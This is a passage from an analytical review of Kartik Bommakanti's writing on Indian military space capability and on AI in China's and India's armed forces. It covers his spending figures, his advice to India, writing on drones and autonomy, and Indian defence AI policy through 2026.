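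Launches are another bottleneck. Small satellites are easier to replace only if India can launch new ones quickly during a war, and its armed forces cannot yet do that. The government's space promotion agency projected 30 launches between January 2024 and March 2025, but ISRO managed fewer than 15 in two years. Scholz reports that the Indian developer of Drishti, a radar and camera satellite weighing only about 150 kg, chose the American company SpaceX to launch it.

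India set up a Defence Space Agency in 2019 to coordinate the army, navy and air force, but the country has no full space command. The air force proposed one in 2012, and the plan stalled partly because the army and navy also claimed a stake in satellites. The service that Bommakanti recommended would also have to include cyber and electronic warfare, so it would probably meet more resistance.

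## Artificial intelligence and India's military modernisation

Bommakanti's main work on artificial intelligence (AI) is *A.I. in the Chinese Military*, which ORF published in February 2020, three years before his proposal for a satellite network. He asked how well China's armed forces would be able to use AI and what this meant for India. Most of his figures stop at 2018. He used "AI" mainly to mean software that recognises images, steers unmanned vehicles and sorts data from sensors. The paper predates chatbots that can write reports and computer code, as well as Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which gave analysts far more evidence of what drones can do.

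### Three stages of modernisation

Chinese defence white papers describe military modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gives an army engines, armour and aircraft. Informationisation links them through computers and networks, so that a radar in one place can guide a missile in another. Intelligentisation builds AI into weapons, sensors and command.

Chinese officials disagree on whether intelligentisation is a new stage or only the last part of informationisation. Bommakanti concluded that the two are inseparable. AI depends on digital networks, and the networks use AI, for example to detect intruders faster than people could.

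The first half of that argument is stronger, because an army without good data links has little for AI to work on, whereas an army can run a digital network for years without AI. India's army still lacks many of these links. In *Emerging Technologies and India's National Security*, Pant and Bommakanti described the end of the army's Battle Management System, which would have given every soldier a handheld computer and all units a shared picture of the battlefield. The defence ministry's production board dropped it in 2018, and army leaders thought the estimated cost of Rs 30 billion too high. By Bommakanti's reasoning, the army would get little from AI until it had such a network.

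### Speed and civilian technology

Bommakanti saw speed as the main military attraction of AI. He drew on the American strategist John Boyd's model of combat as a repeated loop of observing, making sense of what you see, deciding and acting. Whoever completes the loop faster can strike before the opponent reacts. On the disputed border, for instance, a Chinese drone might photograph an Indian gun, software might match the image with radar data, and a rocket battery might fire before the gun moved. Bommakanti thought this suited the PLA's preference for quick, cheap victories through accurate long-range fire. He wrote that effective use of AI could tilt the military balance "decisively" towards China, at least along the border.

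His evidence for this consisted largely of prototypes, simulations and the expectations of Chinese officers. One example was ALPHA, an American program that beat veteran fighter pilots in simulated air combat. He also wrote that automated command removes the risk that human error will make decisions slower or less accurate. That goes too far, because software can mistake a truck for a missile launcher and pass on the error as quickly as it would a correct identification. Elsewhere in the paper, he reported that Chinese engineers were struggling to build a combat vehicle that could identify targets, and that software coped badly with the randomness of battle. In their later chapter, Pant and Bommakanti cited similar doubts from R.K.S. Bhadauria, then head of India's air force, who was unsure that anyone could teach a machine to fight in the air.

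The other main part of Bommakanti's argument was that China's civilian industry now supplied technology to the military, whereas in the 1990s military technology had helped the civilian economy. Software that recognises a face in a shop, for example, can also help a drone find a person. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China uses civilian technology for military purposes. Tsinghua University in Beijing was setting up a military AI laboratory under the direction of the armed forces' science commission, and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were investing heavily in AI.

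More recent reports support this part of the paper. In May 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, from CAPSS, the New Delhi air power institute where Bommakanti once worked, described those three companies as "systematically co-opted" for military AI. A press digest from DRDO, India's defence research agency, lists a March 2025 newspaper report that the PLA was using DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, in hospitals and other non-combat work. These uses are very different from finding and striking targets faster, the gain that worried Bommakanti most.

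### Party control and human control

Bommakanti thought the Chinese Communist Party's habit of central control could undermine the PLA's effective use of AI in war. The Party insists on "absolute leadership" of the armed forces, but AI saves the most time when local commanders, or the machines themselves, can act on what the software finds. He added that the habit of central control might also keep leaders from relying on AI too much. He did not discuss the possibility that AI could strengthen central control by giving leaders in Beijing a live picture of the front. He concluded that the role of AI in Chinese command was "unclear and uncertain". He had expected that role to fall to the Strategic Support Force, which China has since dissolved.

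Bommakanti found no evidence that China wanted to remove people entirely from the control of weapons. China was planning two kinds of AI-guided cruise missile, one that needs no further instructions after launch and one that a commander can redirect or call off. He expected both defence and attack to be highly automated, and thought China might test weapons with less human intervention than the United States would accept. He was less worried about automated air defences than about unmanned aircraft, rocket launchers and ballistic missiles meant for attack.

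Bommakanti's paper urges India to build more weapons but does not say how much human control India should require over them, which is a notable gap.

His published concerns about AI also appear to be limited to its use in war. A search found no work of his on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, or on people losing control of AI outside war. The closest is a sentence in the 2020 paper about a warning from the head of Alibaba that AI could trigger a third world war. The search covered only the works discussed here and three web queries that paired his name with military-technology terms. None of the queries included "alignment" or "loss of control", so the search could easily have missed a short article.

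### The spending figures

Bommakanti wrote that China spends almost $8.5 billion on AI. His own table, which draws on a 2019 study from Georgetown University, gives a wide range for research and development in 2018:

| Chinese AI research and development, 2018 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian basic research | $0.09 billion | $0.29 billion |
| Civilian applied research and development | $1.6 billion | $5.4 billion |
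| Defence | $0.3 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Total | $2.0 billion | $8.4 billion |

The figure in the text is therefore the top of the range, rounded up slightly, and the table labels the total "very low certainty". Using the top of the range also affects his comparisons. He wrote that China spends 18 times as much on applied AI research, and nine times as much on defence AI, as on basic research. The first ratio is about the same at both ends of the range, but the second falls from nine at the top to about three at the bottom. If defence spending was at its lowest estimate and basic research at its highest, the two were roughly equal.

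He also put China's total research spending, on all subjects, at roughly nine times India's, but the table's figures of $409.2 billion and $50.3 billion make it about eight times. His claim that China has more than seven times as many researchers is correct. By these figures, China spends about $104,000 per researcher and India about $92,000, so India's shortfall is mostly in the number of researchers rather than in spending on each one.

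Two other comparisons are weak. Bommakanti found it noteworthy that India was missing from a table of countries' use of AI, but the table covers only seven countries, and India may simply not have been surveyed. He also compared China's 154,000 installed industrial robots with India's 4,800, but such robots mostly repeat fixed movements in a controlled space. He conceded that they were only one indicator and that machines able to learn from their surroundings were much harder to build.

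Bommakanti's broad conclusion holds, since China leads India on every measure he gave, even at the low estimates. The size of China's lead in military AI is less certain. He had no figure for India's spending on defence AI, so he used total research spending instead, and the gap in military AI could be much smaller or larger than the eightfold gap in overall research.

### Advice to India

Bommakanti made four recommendations:

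- **Basic science.** India should spend more on it, as the foundation for AI.
- **A public body for AI.** The government should create one to raise awareness across the economy, along with a military institute modelled on a Chinese one.
- **Skills and risk-taking.** India should train and keep skilled people, and its companies should take more risks. He thought failure cost more in India than in China, and that *jugaad*, the Indian knack for cheap improvisation, would not be enough.
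- **Defence research.** India should expand its research on military AI, which was still at an early stage. His main example of progress was Muntra, an unmanned tracked vehicle with versions for reconnaissance, surveillance and mine detection.

The advice on basic science does not fit well with his evidence. By his account, China had pulled ahead while spending only a "small fraction" of its AI money on basic research. He noticed that this went against the advice of Tsinghua's own experts, but did not ask whether India might also do better to start with applied work. Training more people is easier to justify, given the shortage of researchers.

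He also left out the Defence AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency, which India's defence ministry set up in 2019. Antara Vats recorded both in the AI section she wrote for the 2023 special report by Bommakanti and colleagues. She noted that the council, under the defence minister, had a budget of Rs 10 billion a year, or about $140 million at the exchange rate of the time. On the Georgetown estimates, China's defence AI spending was between two and 19 times as much. The comparison is rough, because the Indian figure is an allocation and covers a different year, but it is more relevant than a comparison of total research spending.

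By 2022 the ministry had documented 75 AI projects close to deployment, and the forces were working on about 100 more. Vats described software that looks for patterns in drone footage, rail-mounted robots that watch for intruders on the border, and a wearable Mandarin translator still in development. But the army's deputy chief, Lieutenant General Shantanu Dayal, called the army's work so far "very rudimentary". Bommakanti had described India's efforts in 2020 as "modest, if not outrightly negligible", which was not far wrong about results, though harsh on the institutions.

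Pant and Bommakanti ranked the navy first among the services in its use of AI, the air force second and the army "a distant third". The navy was using AI in the systems that link its ships' data and track vessels at sea, and in 2020 it opened an AI laboratory at its training base INS Valsura. The ranking relies heavily on plans, laboratories and officers' statements. Several of the tools Vats listed were already in use on India's land borders, which suggests that the army was not as far behind as Pant and Bommakanti thought. In *Towards the Integration of Emerging Technologies in India's Armed Forces* (2023), they also found uneven progress and looked for legal and institutional causes.

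### Drones and autonomous weapons

Yogesh Joshi, who wrote the drone section of the report by Bommakanti and colleagues, was more sceptical about new technology than Bommakanti had been in 2020. He argued that drones strengthen an army only when it combines them with infantry, armour, artillery and air defence. Azerbaijan's drones did well against Armenia partly because Armenia had decrepit air defences and hid its forces poorly. Ukraine's early success owed much to poor Russian preparation. The Taliban and al-Qaeda could hardly shoot back at the American drones that hunted them, but China and Pakistan can shoot back at India's. Most of India's armed drones are slow, propeller-driven aircraft.

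Joshi did see drones as useful for attacking Chinese air defences and supply bases, either in swarms or as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. He wrote that India already owned two Israeli types of loitering munition, the Harpy and the Harop, although Pant and Bommakanti described the air force as merely interested in acquiring them. Joshi also wanted a doctrine for using drones and joint training for their operators, neither of which India had.

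Joshi and Bommakanti agree that integration matters. They disagree mainly over whether accurate long-range fire can decide a war. Bommakanti thought it could bring China a quick victory, while Joshi held that wars are about controlling territory and people, which machines cannot do for an army. Joshi's view fits a border dispute better, since soldiers still have to occupy the disputed land. But a country that wanted only to punish its neighbour or destroy its bases might not need to hold any ground, and Bommakanti's fears would be more plausible in such a war.

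Writers on this subject use the word "autonomous" differently. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from MP-IDSA, another New Delhi institute where Bommakanti once worked, defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. Pant and Bommakanti applied the term to armed drones in general, including the American Predator. The Predator's human crew flies it by remote control and decides when to fire. Calling it autonomous makes autonomous weapons seem more common than they are and obscures who chooses the target.

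### Indian policy since 2024

India has since addressed some of what Bommakanti left out about human control. In 2024 it adopted a framework for judging whether military AI is trustworthy. An Indian delegate told a United Nations committee in October 2026 that the framework's principles include reliability, safety and transparency, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026). Gowri (2026) reported that the April 2024 revision of India's procurement rules explicitly covers projects whose main product is AI output, which should make it easier for the forces to buy software separately from ships or aircraft.

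In March 2026 the Economic Times reported on a joint AI policy for the army, navy and air force. According to *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare* (Pubby, 2026), the policy formally embraces lethal autonomous weapons, drone swarms, AI-powered cyber operations and software that predicts battlefield events. It also promises "meaningful human oversight", which could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer sets the area and time in which a weapon may choose its own targets. MP-IDSA reported that India favours voluntary international commitments on such weapons, so outside rules are unlikely to settle the meaning soon.

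In *The First AI War*, Pradhan (2026) described an unprecedented use of AI in the American and Israeli war on Iran, in the steps from finding a target to striking it. Some of the time AI saves in those steps is time in which a person could have noticed a mistake. In his 2020 paper, Bommakanti treated faster decisions almost entirely as a benefit.

Money and policy have not yet closed the gap in capability. A study for the defence ministry on autonomous weapons found a "gap between our aspirations and the current capabilities of our defence base", according to WebJosh's *MoD study on AI-powered weapons highlights gap between India's aspirations and capabilities*. The forces nevertheless used AI for intelligence analysis and coordination in the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, according to Digital Watch's *India deploys AI to modernise its military operations*. In October 2026 the armed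 forces signed an agreement with Sarvam, an Indian AI company, on research, training and decision support, Hindustan Times reported in *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026). The agreement follows, on a far smaller scale, the Chinese pattern that Bommakanti described, in which civilian companies supply the military.

Bommakanti's advice to concentrate AI on a few weapons and missions has also lasted well. Six years later, his ORF colleague Manoj Joshi gave much the same advice in *AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), arguing that India should close its gaps selectively, favour capabilities that offset a stronger opponent's advantages, and keep humans ultimately in command.

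### Budgets and reform

Bommakanti has written about defence funding more often than about AI. Four of the 48 commentaries on the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) list have the defence budget or a shortage of funds in the title, and none has AI. He wrote all four with Pant, from "Think creatively to offset funds crunch in defence" in January 2020 to "Looking beyond Budget to fund defence" in February 2025. "Future-Ready Forces", another joint commentary, followed in September 2025. ORF files it under international affairs and Indian defence, not technology, so AI was probably not its main subject.

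His other theme has been organisation. Bommakanti edited *A Decade of Defence Reforms Under Modi* (2024), which contains six chapters by other researchers on procurement, higher command, personnel and new technology. He wrote the introductory note, and Prateek Tripathi wrote the technology chapter.

India is short of money for defence. PRS's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis Defence* shows that defence spending fell from 2.3 per cent of GDP in 2014–15 to 2.0 per cent in 2026–27, and that pensions take up about a quarter of the defence budget. China spent 3.6 times as much as India on defence in 2024. But the Rs 10 billion a year set aside for the Defence AI Council is well under 1 per cent of India's defence spending. India could increase that sum several times over without a larger defence budget if the army, navy and air force were willing to give up something else.
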